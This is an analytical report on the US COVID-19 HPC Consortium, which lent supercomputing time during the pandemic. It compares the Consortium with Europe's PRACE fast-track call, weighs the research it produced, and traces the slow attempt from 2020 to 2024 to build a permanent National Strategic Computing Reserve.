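Researchers paid nothing for the computing, and Paul Dabbar of the Department of Energy told Nextgov that power and cooling cost little compared with building the machines. The larger burden fell on people who would otherwise have used the machines. According to the National Science and Technology Council, diverting them delayed projects and advances in other fields, possibly harming long-term competitiveness. The council gives no figures for the delay.

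The Texas Advanced Computing Center, which runs Frontera, has published the most detail. About 30% of Frontera's time went to emergency COVID-19 work between March and August 2020, according to the center's director, Dan Stanzione, who sat on the Consortium's board. He told The Next Platform in spring 2020 that giving COVID-19 projects priority was "stretching out the queues for everybody else". In *Frontera User's Meeting Welcome and Intro* (Stanzione, 2021), a talk to the machine's users the following January, he described the time given to COVID-19 work as time "we can't get back".

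The NSF and Dell paid for the centre to add 396 nodes to Frontera's original 8,008, to make up some of the loss. insideHPC's *TACC’s Frontera HPC System Expansion for ‘Urgent Computing’* (2020) quotes Manish Parashar of the NSF on the need to serve urgent national priorities without sacrificing long-term basic research. Thirty per cent of the machine for six months is about 10.6 million node-hours, and 396 nodes running continuously supply about 3.5 million a year. At that rate, other researchers would not have recovered the time they lost in six months of 2020 until early 2024.

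Other hosts could spare time more easily. NASA already reserved part of its supercomputing for national priorities outside its own work, and it gave COVID-19 researchers that entire reserve. On Summit, the hours came from the programme that covers national emergencies, but the Consortium's allocation equalled more than a third of all the time the programme's projects used in 2020, which left less for its other users.

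Staff time was also scarce, and the National Science and Technology Council acknowledges a significant effect on the workloads of those involved. In Texas, simulations of molecules took up most of the machine time, but researchers in that field had decades of experience with large computers, so they needed less help. Models of the epidemic used far less computing, but many had never run at such a scale. Stanzione's staff spent more time on those models than on anything else, rewriting code, cleaning data and building websites. An emergency scheme that counted only processor-hours would have missed much of what made the modelling possible. Stanzione also thought the epidemic models had the fastest effect, because officials were using them to make decisions.

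### The change of focus and the end

In November 2020 the Consortium announced a second phase, which gave priority to projects that might improve patients' outcomes within six months. It asked in particular for work on four subjects:

- how patients respond to the virus, using large clinical datasets;
- how people respond to vaccines, using data from several trials;
- treatments that use existing drugs, especially in combination;
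- models of the epidemic that draw on many kinds of data.

The organisers later added the study of mutations. They still accepted other proposals.

Jamie Thomas, an IBM executive, told Nextgov that the field had been "kind of an open landscape" at the start, and that more anonymised patient data had since become available. She also said the organisers hoped to attract more proposals. By then, researchers were submitting only one or two a week.

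The second phase did not reverse the decline, probably in part because the Consortium could lend computers but not patient data. Thomas explained that universities obtained the data through their own relationships with other organisations. Hosts also needed secure systems to handle it. In April 2020 Oak Ridge was still preparing a way to process protected health records on Summit that would keep the data encrypted until the last moment, and the laboratory's security officer had not finished reviewing it. Brase and colleagues name the limits on patient data and the lack of a connection to front-line medical work among the reasons patient-related projects did less well than others.

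The Consortium then wound down gradually. Oak Ridge allocated 2.3 million hours on Summit to Consortium work in 2020 and a little over 1 million in 2021. By March 2022 the organisers had turned much of their attention to publicising results and pressing for a permanent reserve. The Consortium accepted no new requests from 1 May 2022. Researchers with time left could use it until their allocations ran out, and the Consortium's home page directed everyone else to the ordinary programmes or to providers they already worked with.

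### Europe's fast-track call

Europe ran a similar scheme through the Partnership for Advanced Computing in Europe (PRACE), an association of 26 countries that gives researchers access to the largest European supercomputers. A small scientific committee started work on 21 March 2020, the day before the White House announced the Consortium, and the first requests arrived within days. *Lessons learned from urgent computing in Europe* (López, Del Debbio and colleagues, 2021) describes the scheme. Members of the committee and heads of the computing centres helped write it, so this too is an account by the organisers.

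| | Consortium | PRACE fast-track call |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals | More than 148 by 1 July 2020 | 80 in four months |
| Acceptance | A little over half | Under half |
| Speed | Review and matching often within a day or two, then onboarding in a day or two | Review in a few days, then allocation in about a week |
| Ordinary procedure | About eleven weeks from deadline to first use (XSEDE) | Five months for a decision |
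| Computing awarded | Unknown | Half a billion core-hours |

A core-hour is the use of one processor core for one hour. Projects used half a billion of PRACE's core-hours over six months, equivalent to about 40% of what an ordinary call would have supplied in that time. The time diverted on Frontera, a single American machine, was similar at roughly 600 million core-hours, though cores differ in speed and not all of that work came through the Consortium.

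The Europeans were more selective, most visibly in drug screening. They received 17 screening proposals, several with similar methods and compounds, and accepted six. Such screening produces many apparent hits that turn out to be medically useless, so the committee required laboratory tests after the computing. It also decided not to support overlapping proposals, although López and colleagues admit that this meant the first team to apply on a subject could beat a better one that applied later. The committee was also wary of opportunists who saw an easy way to get a large amount of computing, and it rejected their proposals or sent them to the regular calls.

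PRACE's committee was more flexible about experience than the Consortium. PRACE normally requires programs that run well on about a thousand cores at once, but the committee relaxed this case by case. It sent some useful but less prepared projects to smaller national machines. The Consortium also had small clusters and cloud services to offer, but it made a team's experience with high-performance computing one of its criteria.

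López and colleagues draw lessons mostly about science rather than administration. They recommend rigorous review even in a hurry, open data documented well enough for others to reuse, looser technical requirements, and more projects that cross disciplines, such as epidemic models that include the economic effects of lockdowns. They also want software engineers to be a permanent part of any supercomputing service. The American organisers put more weight on agreements, standing staff and links with health agencies.

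The two groups do agree that the research most likely to help within weeks, such as modelling the epidemic, came from fields less ready to use supercomputers. López and colleagues conclude that these fields have to prepare in normal times, and that no one should expect a few months of calculation to produce "miracle solutions".

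## What the research produced

By the end of 2021, Consortium projects had produced more than 70 publications, datasets and other products, according to Brase and colleagues. Chemistry journals featured two of the papers on their covers. The organisers do not name any treatment that doctors adopted because of the work. Epidemic forecasts, a small part of the output, had the most direct route to decision-makers.

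### Projects and publications

The COVID-19 HPC Consortium's *Projects* lists 114 projects, each with a title, date and abstract, and sorts all but one into three groups.

| Group | Projects | Main subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Therapeutics | 54 | Design of small drug molecules (21); antibodies, vaccines and other proteins (14); new uses for existing drugs (11) |
| Basic science | 33 | Structure and function of the virus (13); its interaction with human cells (12) |
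| Patients | 26 | Epidemiology (8); course of the illness (6); spread of droplets and aerosols (4) |
| No group given | 1 | Movement of the spike protein |

*Source: counts from the COVID-19 HPC Consortium's list.*

Drug discovery and basic science account for more than three-quarters of the listed projects. The boundary between them is loose, since both include simulations of the spike protein. One of the eight projects listed under epidemiology is plainly a study of antibody fragments.

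The Consortium changed its priorities in November 2020. Work on patients rose from about a fifth of the projects dated before then (17 of 90) to more than a third of those dated from then on (nine of 24).

These totals measure activity rather than benefit. Eleven researchers appear on the list twice, often because a second application continued the first. One group at Michigan State University had ten papers accepted by early 2022, possibly as much as a seventh of the Consortium's output. A publication count gives equal weight to a model of one protein and a forecast that a health department used. It also includes papers that researchers would have written anyway on other machines.

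The count can also understate the benefit, because drug discovery takes years. For example, the Tennessee and Oak Ridge team described its largest screening in full in a 2023 publication, after the Consortium had stopped taking requests.

Most of the abstracts on the list come from applications, so they are better evidence of what a team planned than of what it achieved. The organisers' paper makes only brief claims about results. Six of the projects it highlights give a fair idea of how far the research got.

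### Drug screening on Summit

The most fully documented project was led by Jeremy Smith, director of a biophysics centre shared by the University of Tennessee and Oak Ridge National Laboratory. His team looked for small molecules that would attach to the virus's proteins and stop them from working.

The search had two steps. The researchers first simulated the movement of the proteins' atoms, because proteins flex and a pocket that is closed at one moment may be open the next. *Artificial Intelligence Technologies for COVID-19 De Novo Drug Design*, a review article, describes the method. Summit simulated copies of the same protein at different temperatures and periodically swapped them between temperatures, which reveals more of the protein's possible shapes than simulating a single copy would. The work covered 24 systems built from nine sections of viral protein. The second step was docking,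 in which a program tests whether a molecule fits into a pocket on the protein and estimates how tightly it would bind.

The team first screened about 8,000 compounds, early in 2020. In June it began screening 1.4 billion molecules that a supplier could make to order. According to *SARS-CoV2 billion-compound docking* (Rogers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023), the program tried each molecule against six structures of five viral proteins and calculated 20 possible positions for it on each structure. The calculations for four of the structures ran mainly on Summit, and those for the other two on Google's cloud.

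Docking scores are approximate, so chemists use them mainly to find starting points. Rogers and colleagues cite a review of earlier docking studies in which a median of 13% of the selected compounds turned out to bind, compared with about 0.1% of compounds picked at random. But they also tested the software on several hundred molecules whose positions on the virus's main protease, an enzyme it needs to multiply, were already known from crystals. The June 2020 version typically placed the molecules 6.6 ångströms, or several atoms, from their true positions, while newer programs got within about 2 to 3 ångströms. The older version usually placed the centre of the molecule within 2 ångströms, so it often found the right place but got the orientation wrong. The team now recommends newer software.

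A separate group tested 1,148 compounds against the main protease in the laboratory, chosen from several large computer screenings or for their resemblance to earlier hits. Thirteen, or about 1%, bound to it in a useful way, four bound indiscriminately and 1,131 did not bind. This gives some idea of how hard the problem was, but it is not the hit rate of the Summit screening, because the compounds came from several sources. Rogers and colleagues used the results to check their own scores. The basic docking score separated binders from non-binders better than two machine-learning scores, both of which produced many false positives.

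The organisers report more positive results from Smith's project. By early 2022, experiments had found several new inhibitors of viral proteins and three approved drugs that made live coronavirus less infectious, and two of the compounds were in clinical trials. The organisers do not name the drugs or give any trial results. Doctors were testing many approved drugs against COVID-19 at the time, for many reasons, so the trials alone do not show that the screening led to them. Patients in those trials may have received the drugs, but the organisers' account gives no evidence that the drugs helped them.

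### The COVID Moonshot

The COVID Moonshot also targeted the main protease, but it started from laboratory results. Its members included PostEra, a company that applies machine learning to chemistry. According to PostEra's abstract, the team had already identified more than 60 fragments, or small pieces of molecule, that experiments confirmed attach to the protease. It then invited scientists anywhere to design potential drugs based on these fragments. It received more than 2,000 designs in two weeks, over ten times the number it had expected.

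PostEra needed computing to choose which designs to make and to work out how to make them. AWS's *Updates and early lessons from our COVID-19 HPC Consortium research partners* describes how machine-learning programs on Amazon's cloud helped with the second task by predicting a way to synthesise each compound, which could cut the planning from weeks to days. Amazon supplied the computing and so had an interest in presenting the project well, but planning the synthesis is a plausible bottleneck, because chemists can't test a compound until somebody knows how to make it.

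Brase and colleagues report that by early 2022 the Moonshot had results from more than 300 laboratory tests, and that 20 of the compounds, roughly one in 15, were potent against the protease. The team originally aimed to have a drug tested in animals within four months, but neither AWS nor the organisers report that it met this goal.

The project carried on after the emergency. Its members reported in *Science* in 2023 that they had made more than 2,400 compounds and found a new family of protease inhibitors, which they offered as a starting point for drug development. They had not yet tested a drug in patients. They also published their data, which other researchers have used. *Evaluating the structure-based virtual screening performance of SARS-CoV-2 main protease*, for example, used the Moonshot's database to compare four docking programs on the original protease and the Omicron version.

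Of the six, the Moonshot seems most likely to have lasting scientific value. Its computing was one part of a cycle in which people proposed compounds, chemists made them, and test results guided the next designs.

### Mutations and drug pairs

Guowei Wei's group at Michigan State University first asked for computing to screen 1,600 approved drugs and more than 5,000 experimental ones for any that might work against COVID-19. The group trained its models on 17,679 pairs, each a protein and a drug-like molecule, for which both the structure and binding strength were known, and on about two million more with only binding data.

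By 2022 the organisers were describing a different project, which used IBM's computing to predict how the virus might mutate and how the mutations would affect tests, vaccines and treatments. The change made sense because variants had become the more pressing problem. The predictions had some success. In a 2020 paper the group named five positions on the spike protein where mutations were likely to make the virus more infectious, including 501 and 452. Mutations later appeared at position 501 in the Alpha variant and at position 452 in Delta.

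It is harder to say how anyone used the predictions. Laboratory researchers were measuring the effects of mutations in the same part of the spike protein that year, and health agencies tracked new variants by sequencing patient samples. Brase and colleagues cite ten accepted papers and two in review, but no change to a vaccine or a test.

At Mount Sinai in New York, Jennifer Diaz's team was looking for pairs of drugs that work better together than separately. Its machine-learning program, trained on how drug combinations change gene activity in cells, scored 0.87 in predicting the effect of other combinations, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. With time on Summit, the team made 35 billion predictions and narrowed them to about ten pairs of drugs. In early 2022 the organisers said laboratory tests were under way but gave no results.

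The Mount Sinai project also shows how quickly the medical evidence changed. In its abstract, dated 16 May 2020, the team proposed to begin with drugs that might improve hydroxychloroquine, a malaria treatment that many hospitals were then giving to COVID-19 patients. Less than three weeks later, investigators on the British RECOVERY trial announced that hydroxychloroquine did not reduce deaths among hospital patients. The team had also planned to look at other combinations, so the computing was not necessarily wasted, but the project had lost its most direct way of helping patients.

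### Ventilators and forecasts

Amanda Randles's group at Duke University worked on the narrower problem of sharing ventilators. If a hospital runs out, doctors may have to connect two patients to one machine, which is dangerous because their lungs can differ in stiffness and resistance to airflow. Another team had developed a device to make this safer, and the Duke group had written software to help doctors choose the right version for each pair of patients.

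Doctors at the bedside could not wait for a simulation to run. The group therefore used Microsoft's cloud to calculate the airflow for the full range of patients and ventilator settings in advance, so that the app only had to look up an answer. This also gave the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, a fixed set of results to review. According to the organisers, the computing enabled the team to apply for emergency authorisation. They do not say whether the FDA granted it or whether any hospital used the device on patients. Much of the project's value was as insurance against a ventilator shortage, since nobody would share ventilators otherwise.

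The San Diego project produced forecasts for public officials. John Davis of the University of California, San Diego, proposed to predict how many hospital beds, intensive-care beds and ventilators each California county would need, a week and up to six months ahead. He planned to give particular attention to people with heart disease, lung disease or diabetes, and to those without stable housing. The model ran at the San Diego Supercomputer Center, and the California Department of Public Health published the model's county forecasts of bed use and deaths on its website.

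That gave the work a direct route to the people allocating hospital resources. Brase and colleagues don't say how accurate the forecasts were or identify a decision that the forecasts changed. The second omission is understandable, because officials who look at several forecasts, hospital reports and case counts can seldom say which one changed their decision.

Two other forecasting groups on the COVID-19 HPC Consortium's list had closer links with government. By September 2020, Madhav Marathe's group, listed under Virginia Tech, was supplying six or seven briefings and other products a week to users including the Defense Department's COVID-19 task force and Virginia's health and emergency departments. A Johns Hopkins group produced regular projections for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the health departments of California and Maryland, and several foreign governments.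 These are the clearest cases of Consortium-supported work reaching officials, although the descriptions come from the groups themselves.

Fast results can also mislead. Duncan Watts's team at the University of Pennsylvania used mobile phone location data to build epidemic models and dashboards, starting with Philadelphia. In September 2021 the team asked for time to investigate the data. It had found that using such data involved harmful assumptions and that the results might be misleading, even though such models had influenced important policy decisions. The firms that supplied the data had kept their methods private.

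### What would have happened without the Consortium

Most of the six projects had made substantial progress before they received any time on the Consortium's machines, so a project that used the machines did not necessarily depend on them.

| Project | Work already done | What the computing added |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee and Oak Ridge | Screening of 8,000 compounds on Summit | A library of 1.4 billion compounds |
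| COVID Moonshot | More than 60 fragments and 2,000 designs | Faster selection of designs and planning of synthesis |
| Duke | Splitting device and software | Results for the full range of patients, calculated in advance |
| San Diego | Not stated | Forecasts for California's counties |
| Michigan State | Prize-winning methods for predicting how drugs bind | Larger models, later applied to mutations |
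| Mount Sinai | Tested program and more than 700,000 predictions | 35 billion predictions |

*Sources: COVID-19 HPC Consortium, Brase and colleagues, Rogers and colleagues.*

The Tennessee and Oak Ridge case is the clearest. The Daily Memphian's *UT researcher in Memphis working tirelessly on coronavirus drug* reported that Smith had been screening compounds since early February. His group had picked out 53 promising ones and was sending their names to a laboratory in Memphis for testing. On 5 March, six days before the first talks about a consortium, Oak Ridge Today's *ORNL supercomputer used to identify materials that could help fight coronavirus* (2020) reported that the screening was already public on a preprint server. The Consortium can take no credit for that work, which came before its own project with Smith, dated 4 April.

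The later, much larger screening is a harder case. Docking is easy to split across processors because each molecule's result is independent of the others. The team worked in batches of about 1,024 molecules, and each batch took around ten minutes. If each batch occupied one graphics processor, 1.4 billion molecules would take about 228,000 processor-hours for each protein structure. Summit had 27,648 graphics processors and could in principle have finished in a little over eight hours. A thousand rented processors would have taken nine or ten days. That delay would have mattered little because the laboratory tests and trials that followed took months or years. But somebody would have had to pay for the rented machines, and the cloud runs show only that the method worked without a supercomputer.

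Simulations of protein movement needed large machines more than docking did. Copies of a protein simulated at different temperatures have to exchange information as they run, and a supercomputer's fast internal network is built for this. But many of the researchers who ran these simulations already knew how to get time on large machines. Thomas Cheatham's experienced group in Utah, for example, already had most of its coronavirus software running when it applied to the Consortium.

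Some of the forecasters also had computing from outside the Consortium. The Johns Hopkins group had been developing its model since April 2020, but its project on the Consortium's list is dated November 2021, by which time it was asking for help to continue. Davis's model ran at a supercomputing centre on his university's campus, so he may well have been able to get time there without the Consortium.

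In other projects, a lack of computing power was clearly holding back the work. A laboratory at Columbia University was using electron microscopes to work out how antibodies from recovered patients attach to the virus. It had the microscope, the antibodies and its first images, but described the shortage of graphics processors as a major obstacle. Another San Diego team was sequencing virus samples from sewage and patients faster than it could analyse them. Building a family tree of the sequences from scratch took one to two weeks, but investigators needed it within a day to trace an outbreak.

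Ahmet Yildiz's group at Berkeley used the Consortium's machines to simulate how the spike protein attaches to human cells. The group found that one section of the protein needs to open only part of the way. It credits the Consortium for these results, which it reported in a journal article and a preprint in 2020.

The Consortium therefore probably made a real difference to some projects and little to others. It likely helped most where researchers had data and a working method but no large computer of their own, and less at the national laboratories and among groups with long experience of supercomputers. Nobody has compared successful applicants with similar teams that the Consortium turned down, which would be the most direct way to measure its effect.

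### Exscalate4CoV, Folding@home and a hospital trial

Exscalate4CoV, a project that the European Union supported with about €3 million, tried to take drugs all the way from computer screening to patients. The Italian drug company Dompé led the project, and its partners included supercomputing centres and biological laboratories. In June 2020 they proposed raloxifene, an established osteoporosis drug, based on docking and laboratory tests. Italy's medicines regulator approved a clinical trial that autumn.

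The trial tested raloxifene against a placebo in people with mild or moderate COVID-19, but it recruited fewer than 100. Some evidence suggested that the virus cleared sooner in those who took the drug, but the trial was too small to establish whether they recovered better. Raloxifene did not become a standard treatment. In November 2020, the project docked more than 70 billion molecules in 60 hours, about 50 times as many as the Summit library contained, but the drug that reached a trial had come from the earlier, much smaller search.

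Having a drug company in charge seems to have helped Exscalate4CoV. A named compound, clearly traceable to the computing, reached a placebo-controlled trial within months. But the project could not ensure that enough patients would enrol or that the drug would work.

Folding@home took a different approach, dividing protein simulations into small pieces that run on volunteers' own computers. So many people joined in March 2020 that the network, by its own count, passed one exaflop (1,000 petaflops) across a million home computers. That was more than the Consortium's nameplate capacity at its largest, although neither figure measures useful work.

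The volunteers' machines simulated how the spike protein opens and revealed hidden pockets on several viral proteins. They also ran calculations for the Moonshot. One company on the Consortium's list, Redesign Science, planned to start its own search for protease inhibitors from Folding@home's simulations, so the two efforts complemented each other to that extent. Like the Consortium, Folding@home produced much knowledge about the virus but no treatment during the worst of the pandemic.

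The RECOVERY trial, which the University of Oxford ran in British hospitals, is an example of research with a large direct effect. It randomly assigned patients to different treatments or to usual care alone. In June 2020 it reported results for dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that doctors had used for decades. Of the 2,104 patients who received it, 22.9% died within 28 days, compared with 25.7% of the 4,321 who received usual care. Among patients on ventilators, the figures were 29.3% and 41.4%. British hospitals adopted the drug almost at once, and hospitals elsewhere soon followed.

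The RECOVERY trial did not require a supercomputer. Comparing it with simulations is somewhat unfair, since a trial tests existing treatments and a simulation looks for new ones. But the comparison shows which resources were scarce in the first months. RECOVERY had a simple protocol, access to patients through a national health service, and enough participants to detect a modest benefit, none of which more computing would have supplied.

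The boldest clinical claim on the Consortium's list came from Joy Alamgir's company, ARIScience, which used the Consortium's machines to search for approved drugs that might interfere with the virus. In a second application, in October 2021, it reported that the drug interactions it had found were associated with nearly 25% fewer deaths from COVID-19. The company called this clinical validation, but an association in health records is weaker evidence, because patients already taking a drug may differ from others in ways that also affect their survival. Random assignment guards against this problem. Hydroxychloroquine also looked promising in some early reports, but randomized trials found that it did not reduce deaths.

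### The organisers' verdict

Brase and colleagues conclude that the research contributed significantly to the understanding of the virus and of possible treatments, but that its "direct and near-term impact on the course of the pandemic has been mixed". They see significant impact in some cases, but write that the applications closest to patients were less successful overall than the rest. The record of the six projects broadly supports this judgement, which is candid given that they were campaigning for a permanent successor to the consortium. If anything, "mixed" is a little generous for the drug projects, none of which had produced a proven treatment.

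Besides the limits on patient data and the missing link to front-line medicine, they suggest that groups working on patient care had too little experience of high-performance computing. The missing link seems the most important reason. The forecasting groups whose work reached officials already had links to the CDC, the Defense Department or a state health department, so they knew whom to brief when the Consortium supplied them with computing. Diaz's team and Wei's had plenty of computing, but their results still had to pass through laboratories, companies and regulators that had no obligation to use them. Inexperience may explain why medical groups used the Consortium less, but it cannot explain why the most expert users had so little effect on treatment.

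Patient data mattered most for questions about hospital treatment. A team at IBM, for instance, wanted to work out how doctors should allocate scarce ventilators. Randomised trials would have been ideal, but nobody had time to run them, so the team proposed to imitate them using the records of intensive-care patients. Such a team depends on hospitals for its records, however much computing it has.

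One reasonable defence of the Consortium's emphasis on basic science is that such work often proves useful years later, in ways nobody planned. Oak Ridge Today reported, for example, that the new virus's similarity to the one that caused the 2003 SARS outbreak helped the researchers who ran the first screening on Summit, because they could build on what scientists already knew. Pfizer's Paxlovid, which became the most widely used pill against the main protease, also grew out of SARS research that the company had set aside when that outbreak ended and resumed in 2020.

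The Consortium's results may prove useful in the same way. The Moonshot's data and the 1.4 billion docking results are public, so researchers can use both to test better methods. Rogers and colleagues suggest that their dataset could help train machine-learning programs. A group in Munich used the Consortium's machines to train language models on protein sequences, expecting the models to remain useful after a vaccine arrived. It is too soon to say how much any of this will help against another coronavirus.

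Long-term benefits are a good reason to give scientists computing time, but they do not by themselves justify giving COVID-19 projects priority, because some of the research those projects displaced might also have proved useful later. To deserve priority, a project needs some prospect of helping during the emergency. The forecasts met that test better than most of the drug discovery did.

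## The attempt to build a standing reserve, 2020 to 2026

The Consortium's organisers began planning a permanent successor, the National Strategic Computing Reserve, while researchers were still applying for computing time. The government asked for ideas in December 2020, issued a plan in October 2021 and later opened a pilot office, but the Reserve was still a pilot more than five years after the request for ideas. By contrast, the founders of the Consortium had put it together in less than two weeks in March 2020.

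### The request for information

On 22 December 2020, nine months after the Consortium's launch, OSTP (2020) asked the public how a reserve should work. Two subcommittees of the National Science and Technology Council, the White House body that coordinates science policy across federal agencies, joined in the request. They envisioned a coalition of experts and computer owners that could mobilise quickly. They asked which emergencies should trigger the reserve, how to recruit and compensate suppliers, whether a supplier could refuse, who could apply for computing time, and what they could learn from other strategic reserves.

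The comment period lasted 25 days, over Christmas and New Year, and closed four days before a new president took office. Seven responses arrived, which the National Science and Technology Council lists in its plan of October 2021:

- the Consortium's own executive committee;
- Hewlett Packard Enterprise, Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and Rensselaer, all founding members of the Consortium;
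- the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend American networks and essential services;
- Immortal Machines, a company;
- Jacob Barhak, an individual.

So four of the seven came from the people who had run the Consortium or supplied its computers. CISA was the only respondent whose job included responding to emergencies. The National Institutes of Health, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) did not reply, although the organisers had concluded that not working with those agencies early on had held the Consortium back. With so few outside responses, the exercise was a weak test of whether anyone else wanted a reserve.

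The replies contained some useful disagreement. The executive committee wanted a dedicated office, regular exercises, clear rules for ending an activation, and as few legal barriers as possible. Livermore asked for memoranda of agreement among the participants. Barhak wanted no restrictions on who could apply, and Immortal Machines wanted support for proprietary research.

Hewlett Packard Enterprise, which had the most to say about suppliers, thought each should choose what to contribute, but that none should be able to withdraw a resource once it matched an identified need. That would have turned the voluntary offers of 2020 into an obligation. The company also pointed out that a crisis might disable the reserve's own computers. The pandemic had not done this, but an earthquake or a large cyberattack could.

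### The blueprint's lessons

The council published *National Strategic Computing Reserve: A Blueprint* in October 2021. Its eight writers came from the NSF, the Departments of Energy and Defense, NOAA, and the office that coordinates federal computing research, but none came from a health or disaster agency. They included Manish Parashar and Barbara Helland, who had helped set up the Consortium.

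The council called the Consortium "successful and effective" but did not try to estimate how much its research had affected the pandemic. The case for a reserve therefore rested mainly on how quickly the Consortium had started and the expectation that computing would matter more in future emergencies.

Most of the lessons concern preparations the organisers had no time to make in 2020. The council wanted agencies and suppliers to negotiate agreements before a crisis, and permanent staff to handle applications and arrange access. It also wanted the agencies that respond to a crisis to help set priorities and review proposals from the start.

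The lesson with the widest consequences was that a reserve should not be limited to fundamental research, meaning open and publishable work, as the Consortium was. The council judged that limit inadequate for many of a reserve's most important uses, naming treatments and patient care, cybersecurity, the protection of critical infrastructure, disaster relief, and several uses in homeland security and defence.

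In cybersecurity, for example, a team studying a flaw in power-grid control software cannot publish the details until the flaw is fixed, and may not be allowed to put them on a machine it shares with other users. Tests of an AI system with a dangerous capability could raise the same difficulty.

The council did not apply this lesson to its own design. The blueprint would still require applicants to submit a plan for releasing their data and code to the public domain. The council did not explain how a drug company or a cybersecurity team could comply. Hewlett Packard Enterprise had suggested letting researchers delay publication, which would help with a flaw that engineers can fix in a month, but not with material that has to stay secret.

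### How the Reserve would work

The council compared the Reserve to the Civil Reserve Air Fleet, in which airlines commit aircraft for military use in emergencies, and to the US Merchant Marine, whose civilian ships and crews can serve in wartime. The comparison suits computing fairly well, because the Reserve's machines would run ordinary research until an emergency, much as airliners carry ordinary passengers until the military needs them. The merchant marine also depends on trained crews, and the council likewise emphasized having people ready as well as machines.

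But airlines in the air fleet have contracts and receive peacetime military business in return for joining. The Consortium's members had neither, so the council proposed formal agreements, possible reimbursement, and incentives for taking part between emergencies.

A programme office would run the Reserve. In quiet periods it would recruit suppliers, negotiate agreements and hold exercises. In a crisis it would take in proposals, rank them, assign machines and record how much computing each project used, which the Consortium never managed to do. Afterwards it would return the machines to normal work and write up what went wrong.

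The office would write criteria in advance for activating the Reserve in the kinds of crisis it could foresee. When an event met these criteria, the office would begin an approval process. If a crisis met none of them, the office could ask a separate federal oversight body to activate the Reserve anyway. The office would also write criteria for switching the Reserve off.

Separate oversight makes sense, because an office that runs a reserve has some interest in using it, but it also adds a step. In 2020 the first project started nine days after Gil's call to the White House, and an oversight body that needed a week to convene would use up most of that time. The council did not name the oversight body or set a deadline for its decisions, and it left the criteria to the future office.

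The office would hold at least one exercise a year, each on a different kind of disaster. The exercises would test the software and introduce computing centre staff to the epidemiologists, hurricane modellers and crisis managers they might have to work with. This was the council's main way of building trust before a crisis.

### What it would cost

The council estimated three costs:

- $2 million a year for the programme office;
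- $2 million a year for a shared software platform connecting the suppliers' machines;
- 20% of an agency's yearly investment in computing resources.

Under the last item, an agency buying a supercomputer would get money for a machine 20% larger than it had planned. The agency would use the whole machine for its ordinary work in normal times and, in exchange, give up much more than the added capacity in an emergency. The council based the 20% figure on agencies' experience with similar arrangements, which it did not describe.

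The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) gives agency budgets to which the 20% can be applied. The closest category covers large computing systems but also the development of software for them, so 20% of it is probably more than the council had in mind.

| Agency | Estimated budget, 2025 | 20% of it | President's request, 2026 | 20% of it |
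|---|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy | $771.8 million | $154.4 million | $744.7 million | $148.9 million |
| National Science Foundation | $206.6 million | $41.3 million | $40.3 million | $8.1 million |

*Source: National Science and Technology Council; the 20% columns are calculated from its figures. The Department of Energy's nuclear security agency reports separately.*

At the Department of Energy alone, the extra machines would cost almost 40 times as much as the office and the platform together. A government could therefore set up the administrative side of the Reserve for very little money, but without the extra machines, emergency projects would again take every hour of computing time from other research.

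The extra capacity would largely solve that problem. About 30% of Frontera's time went to COVID-19 work for six months in 2020. A machine with 20% more capacity would make up the lost time in nine months.

Such a plan is vulnerable to ordinary budget cuts, as the NSF's figures show. The President's request for 2026 would cut the agency's spending in this category by about four-fifths. The 20% supplement at the 2025 level would be $41.3 million, slightly more than the whole amount requested for 2026. Congress decides the final figure, and the council notes that its 2026 numbers may differ from actual agency spending. Still, an agency facing a cut of that size is unlikely to volunteer to buy capacity for emergencies.

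The council ended the blueprint with three next steps: an interagency group to work out the details, public events on particular emergencies, and contacts with other reserves. It set no dates or funding for any of them.

### The exercise of August 2024

The Consortium stopped accepting requests in May 2022, seven months after the blueprint, with no successor in operation. The next substantial public document is the *National Strategic Computing Reserve Tabletop Exercise After Action Report* (Cohen and Patel, 2024). By then the government had created a pilot programme office, which Cohen and Patel write led to "renewed interest" in the blueprint. This wording suggests that interest had faded. They do not say when the office opened.

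A tabletop exercise is a structured discussion of how people would respond to an imagined crisis. The Science and Technology Policy Institute, a non-profit research centre that advises the White House, held this one at its Washington office on 21 August 2024. The coordinating office of the federal Networking and Information Technology Research and Development programme (NITRD) sponsored it, working with the pilot office.

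Twenty experts took part, most of them from government agencies and national laboratories. FEMA and the National Institutes of Health sent people, which corrected one of the main omissions of 2020. Two universities took part but no companies did, because the sponsor wanted to hear from government first.

The organisers wanted one natural disaster and one caused by people, both large enough to need a coordinated federal response and heavy computation. They chose these two:

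- a spill of liquefied natural gas in the Chesapeake Bay, near the Cove Point terminal, larger than any on record;
- a large eruption of Mount Rainier in Washington State, which participants considered first at one week and then at six months after the event.

For each scenario, participants moved between four charts and wrote notes on the resources their agencies could offer, the likely users, the criteria for choosing among requests, and the legal authorities that would apply. They then discussed what they would need from one another. Finally, each named a near-term step that would get them about 15% of the way to a solution.

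Nobody ran software or moved data in the exercise, so it didn't test how fast a reserve could deliver computing. Cohen and Patel describe the Reserve as "not yet an operational entity" and the event as a way to gather views on its development. Participants also did little preparation. The institute received six completed questionnaires from the 20 people it had invited.

The participants could not settle which emergencies the Reserve was for. FEMA had more than a dozen emergencies in effect at the time, and nobody thought the Reserve should respond to all of them. But they also did not want to limit it to events as rare as COVID-19. They broadly agreed that some regional and local disasters should qualify, without saying which.

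They were equally undecided about the type of work. Planners had intended the Reserve to support research, such as predicting how an eruption would affect the atmosphere. But some of the most valuable computing in a disaster is operational, such as planning evacuation routes or predicting where a fire will move. Operational work requires the model, the data and the machine to be ready beforehand, because an emergency manager who needs an evacuation plan tonight can't wait a day for a committee to read a proposal, as a research team can.

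Almost three years after the blueprint, the Reserve's scope was still unclear. This was a serious gap, because officials cannot write activation criteria, estimate costs or decide which agencies should sign agreements until they know which crises the Reserve will serve. Several participants said that clarifying the scope should come first.

Participants found it easier to say what the Reserve could do between crises. It could, at little cost, keep a directory of machines, data and specialists, track agreements among agencies, and explain to emergency managers what large computers can do for them. Participants favoured winding down an activation gradually and telling every project at the outset that its support was temporary.

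### Legal authority

Cohen and Patel identify legal authority as the main obstacle to agencies' participation. A federal agency can spend money and use its equipment only for purposes the law allows, so a willing director may still be unable to lend a machine. Participants thought agencies could solve most technical problems fairly quickly with enough attention, but getting permission to share resources could take months and might need a new law or an order from the President, even during a crisis.

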